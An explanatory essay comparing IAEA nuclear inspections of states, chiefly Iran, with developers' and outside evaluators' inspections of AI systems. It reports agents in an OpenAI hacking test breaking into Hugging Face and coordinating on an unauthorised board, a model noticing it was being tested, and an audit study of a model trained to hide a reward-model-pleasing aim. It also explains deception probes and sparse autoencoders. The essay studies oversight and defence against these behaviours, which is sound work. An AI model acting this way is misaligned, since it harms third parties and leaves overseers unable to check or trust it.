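# Inspecting states and inspecting AI systems: which differences help assurance and which undermine it

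## What is inspected, by whom, and what a clean result is worth

An inspection is a check on a party that may have something to hide. The best-known inspectors of this kind work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. They visit reactors, fuel plants and stores to find out whether a state has turned civilian nuclear material to weapons. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems similarly need to find out whether a system has aims or abilities that nobody meant to give it. Writers on AI policy often take the IAEA as a model because it has decades of practice with parties that may deceive it. But AI systems are very different from states, and some of the differences make the AI inspector's work easier, while others make it harder or perhaps impossible. The term *inspectee* means the party under inspection, whether a state, a company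 or an AI system.

### How the IAEA inspects a state

Safeguards are the technical measures the IAEA uses to check that a state's nuclear material and activities stay peaceful. States accept them by agreement, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude such an agreement, according to the IAEA's outline of the basics.

A state declares the amount and location of all its nuclear material, inspectors check the declaration, and the agency reports the result. For a single facility, according to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), the declaration gives the type of material, its quantity, its exact location, its form (pellets, powder, gas or solution) and any change since the last report. Inspectors then visit the site, measure the material, compare the building with its declared layout, and leave cameras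 and seals behind. Analysts check whether what the facility held before, plus what came in, minus what went out, matches what the inspectors found. They also compare the state's reports and the inspectors' measurements with other information, including satellite images, scientific papers and whatever other states volunteer. A government that falsifies its records therefore has to keep them consistent with a good deal of evidence it does not control.

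The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes a yearly cycle of collecting information, planning, inspecting and drawing a formal conclusion about each state. The scale is modest for a job that covers most of the world. In 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 checks in the field, took nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

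Most of this work checks what the state has declared, which does not include secret plants. To find those, the agency depends on its own analysis and on tips from national intelligence services (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Until 1991 the agency concentrated on declared sites because it believed any secret programme would have links to them. Iraq's weapons programme had no obvious links to declared sites and was discovered only after the country's defeat in the Gulf War, according to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

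Baker finds no known major failure of safeguards in states that have accepted the protocol, whereas the older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. The weapons programmes behind those facilities all ended or came to light before they produced a bomb. The protocol's record is good, but it would not include undetected failures. States that volunteer for the most intrusive checks may also have the least to hide.

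The IAEA grades its conclusions by what it was able to check. The strongest is that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". In a statement to the agency's board, the EU (2026) noted that the agency reached this "broader conclusion" for 75 states in 2025 and was still evaluating another 63 with the same agreements in force. For those 63, and for 32 states without the protocol, the agency concluded only that *declared* material had remained in peaceful activities. It drew no conclusion for 11 states with an outdated agreement on small quantities, according to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a news report on the agency's annual statement.

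Even the strongest grade goes beyond the evidence. The inspectors have established only that they found no sign of diversion or secret activity, and the Belfer Center paper suggests that the agency could defend its conclusion more easily if it claimed no more than that.

The agency also cannot make up for a missing step. In January 2026 it told Iran that without declarations, reports and access it could not conclude that all declared material had stayed in peaceful use, according to a paper for its board (IAEA, 2026). In September the board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The Council decides on any penalty.

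### How an AI model comes about

Enrichment plants and reactors have designers who can say what each part is for, but an AI model does not. Engineers write a program with a fixed structure and a very large number of adjustable values, called *weights*, which start as random numbers and eventually determine what the model does. The engineers also write a training procedure. In its longest phase, for a language model, the program receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. The procedure scores how far the prediction missed, calculates which way each weight should move to reduce the error, and moves every weight a little in that direction. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. In later phases, developers adjust the same weights further by showing the model examples of good answers, or by letting it attempt tasks and reinforcing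 whatever earned a high score.

No one writes a model's aims into it directly. Developers write down what they want from a model, sometimes at length, but this document shapes the weights only as training text or through the examples and scores that developers derive from it. Many different settings of the weights could earn the same scores. A model that answers honestly everywhere might look identical throughout training to one that answers honestly only where it expects a check. If training produces the second kind, the model is *misaligned*, meaning it pursues aims its developer did not intend. The developer therefore knows the whole training procedure but only partly understands the resulting model. It can inspect the finished weights, but these are numbers with no accompanying explanation of what they do.

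### Three pairs of inspector and inspectee

Discussions of "inspecting AI" tend to mix up three relationships.

In one kind of inspection, an inspectorate checks a state, as the IAEA does with Iran. An international body that checked whether a government kept to a treaty on AI would be another example. Both sides are political actors, and the state can bargain over what the inspector sees.

An outside evaluator is a body other than the developer that inspects an AI system or the developer's claims about it, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute tests advanced models before release, but Rost (2026) observes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that it needs the companies' permission to do so and cannot compel disclosure, demand changes to a model or block a release it considers unsafe. A company in this position behaves somewhat like a state, with secrets, lawyers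 and a reputation to protect.

The remaining relationship is between a developer and its own AI system. The developer made the system it inspects, owns it and can switch it off. It has nothing to negotiate, at least with present systems, but it may not be able to make sense of what it finds.

The mix-up matters because a single test by an outside evaluator involves two of these relationships at once. The evaluator needs the company to be frank about whether this is the version customers will get, and the model's behaviour to be informative. A perfectly candid company can hand over a model that conceals an ability, while another company may submit a model that conceals nothing but is tamer than the one it releases. Better access to the company's files would help the evaluator detect the tamer version, but might not help reveal the concealed ability.

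### What the published comparisons compare

Published comparisons with the IAEA mostly concern states and companies. Krawec says the existing debate over an "IAEA for AI" is about a formal regulatory body, an idea critics often dismiss because the technologies, enforcement powers and role of states differ between the nuclear and AI cases.

Baker asks whether states could verify each other's compliance with treaties governing the training of large AI models on thousands of specialised chips. One such treaty rule might require training to stop once a model reaches a certain level of skill in cyberattack. Inspectors would rely on mechanisms built into the chips and on visits to data centres. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no greater than those nuclear arms control has already handled. That preparation is considerable. Somebody has to develop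 affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data on them, and states have to set up a limited system early that they can later extend. This fairly hopeful conclusion concerns hardware and training runs. Such inspections could confirm how a company trained a model without showing what goals the model acquired.

Krawec looks for a counterpart in model development or computing hardware to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses, mostly treating developers as the equivalent of states. A public database of open-source information about AI companies scores high on feasibility because it needs nobody's consent. Voluntary reporting by developers scores in the middle. A compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre scores low because no institution has the power to demand one. All of these tools concern what companies do and disclose.

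Rost comes closest to addressing the relationship between people and the AI system itself. The paper rates six arrangements for overseeing AI, from sentencing software to the voluntary promises of leading AI companies, on six criteria from political theory, and includes the IAEA as an analogy. The agency gets the top mark for accountability because its inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. Rost argues that nothing comparable exists for AI, since a test can reveal that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. On this view, an inspector must be as capable as the inspected party to check its capabilities, but not to carry out physical checks.

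This comparison is partly right, but it makes nuclear inspection look more reliable than it is. Inspectors can count declared material, but the Belfer Center paper shows that the IAEA also struggles to prove a negative when it looks for undeclared material, and relies on expert judgment. The claim that only an equally capable inspector can check capability also goes beyond the evidence, which consists of one author's ratings of six cases. Rost acknowledges that the sample cannot separate the effect of highly capable systems from that of young and weak institutions.

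### Five differences

The table sets the three relationships side by side. The contrast that matters most is between the outer columns.

| Difference | A state before the IAEA | A developer before an outside evaluator | An AI system before its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse | Can withhold declarations, bar inspectors or leave the treaty | Can often decline or limit access | Has no right to refuse; could resist only through its behaviour |
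| Authorship | The IAEA built nothing that it inspects | The evaluator did not build the model | The developer wrote the training procedure, though not the resulting aims |
| Visibility of the inside | Sites, samples and records, but not a government's intentions | Whatever the company opens | All the weights and every step of computation, which people can interpret only in part |
| Copies and memory | One state, which remembers each inspection and prepares for the next | One company, which also remembers | Any number of identical copies, which need not remember earlier tests |
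| Relative capability | Roughly equal in skill | The company usually knows its model better | The system may outmatch its developer in some matters, and in more as it improves |

Most of the rows appear to show advantages that a developer has over a nuclear inspector, but the last row can undermine them. Full access to a system's internals helps only as far as the inspector understands them, and testing a thousand copies adds little if each one recognises the test and behaves well until it ends.

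Here, "more capable than the inspector" means able to know or do what the inspector cannot in the matter inspected. Beating every human at chess does not make a model better at hiding a flaw in a piece of software. But Rost cites a report by the UK institute according to which leading models complete cybersecurity tasks that call for more than ten years of professional experience. If such a model writes a program and the reviewer has two years of experience, the model may well be more capable than the inspector in the matter inspected. Researchers have to measure how large the gap is in a given matter.

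### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 AI systems, or 20%, have a serious hidden fault. Suppose also that an inspection always passes the sound ones and catches a share *d* of the faulty ones. If *d* is 90%, the inspection stops 180 faulty systems and lets 20 through, together with the 800 sound ones. Of the 820 systems with a clean result, 20 are faulty, which is 2.4%. In general:

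chance of a fault after a clean result = 0.2(1 − *d*) / (0.2(1 − *d*) + 0.8)

With *d* at 50%, the chance is 11%. With *d* at 10%, it is 18%, so the inspection has barely lowered it from the starting figure of 20%.

These figures are illustrative. Nobody knows what share of AI systems have serious hidden faults, and the starting share makes a large difference. At *d* = 50%, a clean result lowers a starting share of 2% to 1%, but lowers a starting share of 50% only to 33%. Whatever the starting share, a clean result multiplies the odds of a fault by 1 − *d*, so someone who thinks 20% is far too high or far too low can apply the same rule to another number.

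An inspection also has a different *d* for each kind of violation. Before 1991, the IAEA probably had a high *d* for material missing from a declared store and a very low one for a secret programme with no links to declared sites. A clean report on Iraq was therefore some evidence that no declared material was missing, but almost no evidence that Iraq had no secret programme. The same applies to an AI system, where *d* is higher for an obvious fault that any test might reveal than for one the system itself conceals.

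Repeating an inspection helps only when the inspections miss different faults. Two inspections that each independently catch half of the faults together catch three quarters, and the chance of a fault drops from 11% after one clean result to about 6% after two. If both miss the same faults, the chance stays at 11% however often the inspector repeats them.

*d* is hard to measure. The IAEA cannot create a hundred states with secret weapons programmes and count how many its inspectors expose. AI developers have an advantage here because they can run a similar test. They can train some models to have a known fault, give them to inspectors who do not know what the fault is, and count how often the inspectors find it. The resulting detection rate applies to other systems only if their faults are about as hard to find as the planted ones.

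## Settling access: who can refuse an inspection

A detection rate is useful only if the inspection takes place. Before the IAEA measures anything in a country, that country has agreed in writing to who may inspect, where they may go and how much notice they must give. A developer needs no such agreement with its AI system, which is probably the clearest advantage of inspecting AI systems over inspecting states. But this advantage applies only to copies the developer controls, and it does little for anyone outside the company.

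### What a state may limit

Most safeguards agreements follow an IAEA template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. The template gives a state a say in how inspectors work.

The state can object to individual inspectors. The agency needs the state's consent before assigning an inspector to the country, and if the state later withdraws that consent, the agency has to propose someone else. The agency's board takes up the matter only if repeated refusals impede inspections. By September 2024 Iran was barring uranium-enrichment experts from the inspection team, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's news report *Grossi*. Inspections could continue, but presumably with fewer people able to recognise something odd in an enrichment plant.

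The template also restricts where inspectors go. On routine visits they may enter only "strategic points" and read the accounting records. The agency picks these points after studying a plant's design, so that measurements from all of them combined are enough to track the material through the plant. An inspector there can detect that uranium is missing from the process, but has no general right to enter other parts of the plant. If routine visits leave the agency unsure, it can ask for a special inspection elsewhere, which again requires the state's agreement. Iran's agreement, as the IAEA published it, repeats the clause on strategic points almost word for word.

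The agency must normally give at least 24 hours' notice of routine visits to processing plants and sealed stores that hold plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice for other facilities. It may make some visits unannounced.

Several clauses protect secrets. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and a state can insist that inspectors read a sensitive design document on its own premises and leave it there. A state may also take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as a submarine reactor. It must tell the agency how much material is involved and promise not to make weapons from it, but the agency learns nothing classified about the activity.

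The Additional Protocol, whose standard text is INFCIRC/540, loosens many of these limits. States that accept it send the IAEA an expanded declaration covering every part of their nuclear fuel cycle. The agency can ask to visit any location it specifies with 24 hours' notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. For some inspections at declared facilities, two hours' notice is enough, or less in exceptional circumstances. At a place the state never declared, inspectors may at first collect only environmental samples, for example by wiping dust from surfaces. If the samples don't resolve the agency's question about the site, inspectors can look around and use radiation detectors.

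The protocol also provides for *managed access*, meaning inspection under limits that protect the inspected party's secrets. A state might cover a piece of equipment or keep inspectors away from a control screen. The limits must still let inspectors do what is necessary to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

| | Standard agreement (INFCIRC/153) | Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) |
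|---|---|---|
| Named inspectors | The state must consent to each | Each counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months |
| Places | Agreed strategic points on routine visits | Any place on a declared site, and other locations for sampling |
| Usual notice | 24 hours or a week | 24 hours, or two hours for some visits to declared sites |
| Secrets | Minimum information; sensitive designs stay on the premises | Managed access |
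| Can a state decline it? | Not if it has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons | Yes |

The last row matters most. Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006, and again for a second period that ended in February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Since then the agency has had no updated declarations under the protocol and no access to the additional places it covers. That same month, the agency also lost access to the workshops where Iran makes and tests centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. So it was already inspecting a smaller part of Iran's programme more than four years before the bombing began.

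### Why states want limits

A state that accepts inspectors lets foreign officials into some of its most sensitive buildings, which many governments would regard as a loss of sovereignty even if they had nothing to hide. Nuclear firms also have commercial reasons to object. A company that sells enrichment equipment does not want a rival to learn how its centrifuges work, so the 1972 template requires the agency to protect industrial secrets and avoid undue interference in the running of plants.

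Some limits on access serve the purpose of the inspection. Detailed knowledge of an enrichment plant would help another country build one, so inspectors who learn more than they need might spread the technology they are supposed to contain. Managed access exists partly to prevent this.

States may also fear that findings will guide an attack. The agency cannot freely pass what it learns to other governments, but it can give its board the information the board needs. In November 2025 the board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium, including its locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels. The United States, which had bombed three Iranian nuclear sites that June, sits on the board. The agency's report of 4 June 2026 became public six days later. It contained no current locations because the agency had none, but a report after successful inspections might contain them.

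Covering a machine would not solve this problem, because the inspectors need to find out where the uranium is. The agency could perhaps tell its board less than its inspectors know, but the board would then have to trust a conclusion without seeing all the evidence for it.

### Iran since June 2025

The agency stopped inspections first, halting its work in Iran when Israel attacked the country on 13 June 2025. By the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, which replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

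In September Rafael Grossi, the director general, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities. Grossi told the board that the text would remain confidential, as is usual for such documents, according to the IAEA (2025). By 19 November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, according to another IAEA statement (2025). The next day the board adopted its resolution asking for detailed reports, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. Inspectors still got further access to undamaged sites, according to WDEF's February 2026 news report, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped its inspections for a second time.

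Since then inspectors have worked only at Bushehr, a nuclear power plant that Russia helped build. They went there on 1–3 June 2026 and, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026), again on 12–15 September. JNS counts the September visit as the only one since the 2025 strikes, but the agency's own reports record several others.

Russia, China and Iran say that Tehran allowed every inspection planned at Bushehr in 2026, according to 72news.ru's *Иран допустил все инспекции МАГАТЭ на АЭС «Бушер» в 2026 году* (2026). This seems to be true, but Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to about 4.5%, and the agency's main concerns are about other sites. Bushehr accounts for three of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities. The 2025 strikes left another ten intact, including research reactors, laboratories and a waste store. These have been closed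 to inspectors since February 2026, along with the bombed sites.

The most important gap concerns 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. If Iran enriched it further, it could be enough for as many as ten weapons, according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026). Inspectors had verified nearly all of it before the war. Satellite images later showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but the agency cannot tell from them what the vehicles carried. Grossi told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no work to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. Iran could have moved the uranium without repairing them, so this is very little evidence about what happened to it.

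Inspectors have also never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned a visit for June 2025 but cancelled it when the war began. As of June 2026, it did not know precisely where the plant was.

In November 2026 the agency reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, according to Arab News. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, stresses that it has never reported the diversion of a single gram. Both statements can be true, because the agency can be unable to rule out diversion without having found any. In the earlier formula, *d* is close to zero at a site that nobody visits, so the lack of a finding barely changes the odds of a violation.

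Even if access resumes later, inspectors may not be able to account for all the material. They normally rely on an unbroken chain of measurements, seals and camera recordings, which the agency calls continuity of knowledge. If the chain breaks, they have to find and measure the material again and compare the results with old records. They could then find it hard to tell whether any shortfall came from bombing, poor estimates or diversion.

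Iran gives several reasons for keeping the sites closed. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, argued that safe access was "materially impossible" for the same reason that the agency had withdrawn its own staff. He cited two rules of treaty law, on obligations that become impossible to perform and on a fundamental change of circumstances. On his account, Iran has not suspended its obligations but is unable to carry them out, which is hard to reconcile with the law of July 2025.

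Other officials have set conditions for access. Iran's atomic energy chief wanted an approved protocol for wartime inspections (Press TV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). In November Iran told the agency that even talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Two days later Kazem Gharibabadi, the deputy foreign minister, ruled out access until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions had been met. He said the request to inspect was "likely aimed at assessing the effectiveness of American weaponry" (Arab News, *Iran rules out UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites until war ends*).

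The United States, Britain, France and Germany reject the safety argument. They told the board that no technical reason prevented access and that inspectors had long been ready to return (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

The danger is real, as American aircraft struck an Iranian missile site on 17 November, two days before the four powers made their statement. But it has not made every visit impossible, since inspectors worked at Bushehr in June after Iran had reported attacks on that site on four dates in March and April. In February the agency also said that it could examine the design of the unseen Isfahan plant in an office in Tehran if the site was unsuitable, but Iran had still not provided the information by June. Iran therefore appears to be partly facing a genuine obstacle and partly bargaining. The proportions hardly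 matter to anyone relying on the agency's conclusions, because the inspectors learn equally little either way.

### What a developer can do without asking

None of the limits in the 1972 template applies when a developer inspects its own model. The developer chooses the inspectors and can examine any part of the system without notice. It can inspect one copy while another serves customers, so the inspection doesn't interrupt production. Any commercial secrets the inspection reveals already belong to the developer.

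Continuity of knowledge is also easier to preserve for an AI system than for a state. A company can save the weights at many points in training and record everything the system writes. If it suspects a fault a year later, it can run new checks on a saved version, whereas the IAEA cannot restore Iran to its condition on 12 June 2025 and inspect it again.

However, all this depends on the developer keeping custody of the model. A company that publishes a model's weights can still inspect its own copy, but it cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded or see what they do with them. If someone stole the weights, the company could not control those copies either. Even a copy the developer believes is contained may be able to act outside its boundary.

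In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on *agents*, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks. Agents in the test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards for a later model, acknowledges that the agents compromised a third party.

According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which the company published in August, and press coverage of it, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a separate investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a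 board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

During those nine days OpenAI had the right to stop and examine its agents, and no one could have refused it access, but it did not know there was anything to examine. METR judged that the attack was mainly a way of finding out how the test's scoring program worked, so the agents do not seem to have been resisting inspection. The incident still shows that a developer can be wrong about where its systems are acting and which of them are in contact with each other, even in a test it set up itself.

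The developer's advantage held in another respect. Complete records had not prevented the failure, but they helped to explain it. METR was able to study the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration afterwards, in a case with hundreds of participants. Investigators of a state's secret programme would rarely get anything similar.

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring, and held back certain larger runs until 28 August. Based on later tests, it believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the agents being examined had weaker protections than the agents customers were using. A test of how well a model can hack has to leave out safeguards that block hacking, because they would hide what the model can do. Inspections may therefore need stronger containment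 the more closely they examine a model.

The company has since built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets placed in the surrounding security systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after the targets in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, while the newer Astra never did. This is encouraging, but the result comes from a simulated environment and doesn't show whether a future system would stay inside a boundary that had a flaw its developer had missed.

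### What outside evaluators have to negotiate

An outside evaluator has none of the developer's rights over the system, so it has to settle with the developer how long it may test, which version it gets, how deeply it may look and what it may publish. The IAEA settles similar questions with states.

Evaluators often have little time. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, received an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, according to Anthropic's system card. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. In Apollo's preliminary tests, the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's aims without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment. An evaluator in this situation can at least decline to issue a conclusion, much as the IAEA does when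 a state withholds access, but in this case that did not prevent the release.

The depth of access varies. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read some of the model's reasoning and answered a list of questions about the model's training. METR could not have learned these things from the model's answers alone. According to The Next Web, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before release in 2026 with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. These are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests, so with them on, the institute would have learned more about the classifiers and less about the model.

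OpenAI's published results for Astra's hacking skill come from a restricted programme for security professionals, and the default version for customers refuses much of this work. An evaluator who received only the default version could easily conclude that the model was less capable than it is. The level of access can also determine whether an evaluator finds a fault. In one audit experiment, only the team limited to outside access missed the planted fault.

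Evaluators and companies also have to negotiate publication. METR evaluated GPT-5 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its public report because METR had received sensitive information. METR disclosed this condition in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025) and added that its other published reports had not required such approval. The condition does not show that OpenAI removed anything important, but readers cannot check whether it did, and a company's right of approval may influence what an evaluator puts in the first draft.

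Companies' reasons for such limits are similar to those of nuclear states. They want to protect trade secrets from competitors. Storing the weights in more places creates more opportunities to steal them, and a full account of how a model carried out an attack might help others repeat it. An evaluator could meet some of these concerns by working on the company's premises, as IAEA inspectors do when they examine sensitive designs.

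The limits on IAEA inspectors come from a public template and apply to inspections that the state has already accepted in law. An AI evaluator usually depends on a private invitation, and its terms can differ each time. That leaves most outside evaluators in a weaker position than the IAEA has in an ordinary member state, and closer to its current position in Iran.

Two developments in 2026 could change this. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for embedded third-party evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised that his company would do the same. Such evaluators might see internal versions of a model months before release, along with results that the company would otherwise keep private. Their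 value will depend partly on whether they can choose what to examine, talk to staff in private and publish bad news without approval, and partly on whether the companies keep their word under pressure. Iran, for example, voluntarily applied the Additional Protocol for years, which gave inspectors real access, and then decided to stop.

The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model without an invitation from its provider. It has been able to use this power, under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, since 2 August 2026. It may do so when the documents it has requested are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.

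On paper, this power goes further than anything voluntary evaluators have. But the Commission must state a purpose for each request, and the Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the EU market. A model a company uses only in its own laboratory may fall outside the power, even though the Hugging Face incident shows that a model can do harm at that stage. The Commission also needs people who know what to ask for.

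### How much reaches the public

Suppose a developer with full access finds 80% of the serious faults in its systems, and outsiders learn of half of those. Outsiders then learn of 40% of the serious faults (0.8 × 0.5).

With the earlier figures of 1,000 systems and 200 faulty ones, the developer finds 160 faults and discloses 80. To the developer, 840 systems look clean, of which 40 (4.8%) are faulty. Outsiders see 920 that look clean, and 120 of those (13%) are faulty. The same inspections therefore give much weaker assurance to anyone who relies on the developer's announcements. The difference would be smaller if the developer repaired the faults it did not disclose, but outsiders would have to trust the developer about the repairs too.

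An outside evaluator can narrow the gap. If it catches 30% of all faults by its own methods, independently of what the developer finds and discloses, a fault stays unknown to the public only when the developer doesn't disclose it and the evaluator doesn't catch it. That happens in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of cases, so the public's detection rate rises from 40% to 58%. If the evaluator instead found no faults itself but could read and publish all the developer's results, the rate would rise to 80%. On these invented numbers, the right to read and publish the developer's results raises the detection rate more than permission to run a separate, weaker test.

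## Reading the system from the inside

The IAEA can use dust from a building's walls to work out what passed through it, but it cannot examine the thinking of the officials who ordered the work. A developer can get much closer to examining an AI system's thinking because it can record every number the system computes on the way to an answer, though those numbers are hard to interpret.

### What the developer can open

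The weights describe a model completely, but there are billions of them and nobody can read them directly. Most tools work on *activations*, the values a model computes from its weights while it processes a particular input. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. The weights stay the same between conversations, while the activations change with the text the model reads or writes. Researchers call access to weights and activations *white-box* access, and access to inputs and outputs alone *black-box* access.

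The developer also has the training data and can search it for texts that might have taught the model something unwanted. If the developer saved versions of the model during training, it can find out when a behaviour first appeared and what the model had just been trained on. An outside evaluator would have to negotiate for access to the data and the saved versions.

None of this tells the developer what the numbers mean, because the weights came out of training and no design document explains them.

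Activations, the numbers a model computes internally, are harder to interpret than nuclear measurements. When inspectors report 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, a second laboratory with the same samples should get about the same figures, and inspectors can use known physics to calculate how much further enrichment a weapon would need. Suppose instead that the 1,409th activation in a model's fortieth layer is 2.7. That number has no unit, and its effect depends on what later layers do with it. If the developer retrained the model from different random starting values, the 1,409th activation would probably do something else. Researchers can interpret an activation only by finding out when it occurs and what happens when they change it, and two careful researchers might describe it differently.

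Inspectors also cannot tell from uranium measurements what a government intends to do with the material. An AI inspector has evidence closer to the system's aims, but the tools for interpreting it are much less reliable than those for measuring uranium.

### How the tools work

A *sparse autoencoder* breaks activations down into parts that people have a better chance of understanding. It is a small second network, which researchers build and use roughly as follows:

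1. They run the model on a large amount of text and save the activations from one layer.
2. They train the second network to rebuild each saved activation from a long list of building blocks, called *features*, using as few as possible at a time.
3. For each feature, they collect the passages on which it is most active, and a person or another AI model writes a label such as "recipes" or "legal threats".
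4. During an audit, they look up which features are active while the model does something odd.

In symbols, the network approximates an activation *x* as

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

where each *d* is a feature's fixed pattern, each *f* is how strongly that feature is active, and *b* is a constant. Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …). The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises using many features at once. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions that lose more of the original. Anything the features fail to rebuild drops out of view, and that could include the sign of a fault.

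A *linear probe* answers a single question chosen in advance, such as whether the model is being deceptive. Researchers collect examples for which they know the answer, record the activations for each, and fit a formula:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *c*

The *a*'s are the activation's numbers. Researchers choose the *w*'s and *c* so that deceptive examples score above zero and honest ones below. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with honest answers near (1, 4) and deceptive ones near (3, 1). The score *a*₁ − *a*₂ would be about −3 for honest answers and 2 for deceptive ones.

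A probe takes little enough compute to run on every answer a model gives. But it depends on somebody labelling the examples correctly and on deception leaving a similar trace each time. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) consider it an open empirical question whether deception does so, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim consider it unclear how well such probes detect deception in practice, in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*.

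A developer can also compare a model before and after extra training. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, run both versions on the same 10,000 passages of web text and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each passage. They subtract the old activations from the new and average the results across passages, which gives one difference for each of the five positions. Another technique translates each difference into 20 candidate words, and a judge model counts how many relate to the purpose of the extra training. If that training had taught a model to favour Russia, words such as "Moscow" might appear even though the passages had nothing to do with Russia.

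This comparison needs an earlier version that lacks the fault but is otherwise similar. If the fault developed gradually throughout training, any version without it would also differ in many other ways.

### The blind auditing game

An *alignment audit* is an investigation of whether a model has hidden aims or unwanted behaviours. To test whether such audits work, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and had other researchers look for it (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Anthropic, 2025).

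The aim concerned *reward models*, which are AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of a human judge. The training reinforces whatever scores well. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on documents that described these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

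The model also exploited errors from the remaining five. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly favour them, so the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general aim of scoring well with reward models. At first its answers readily revealed this aim, so the researchers also trained it never to give its reasons.

Four teams then investigated the model, knowing only that something was wrong with it. Three had a sample of its training data, but the fourth did not. The fourth team also had only black-box access to the model, according to the Deception Team at FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026).

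The teams chatted with the model and noted its many oddities. When asked to rate its own character, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. The teams also wrote the first words of its answers, which sometimes led it to reveal that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. Some teams also searched through sparse-autoencoder features. Eventually the organisers showed every team one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason.

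The three teams with training data answered correctly, and the fourth did not. The decisive step was finding the few documents that described the invented errors. A team could then read the full list or prompt the model for all the information it could give on the subject.

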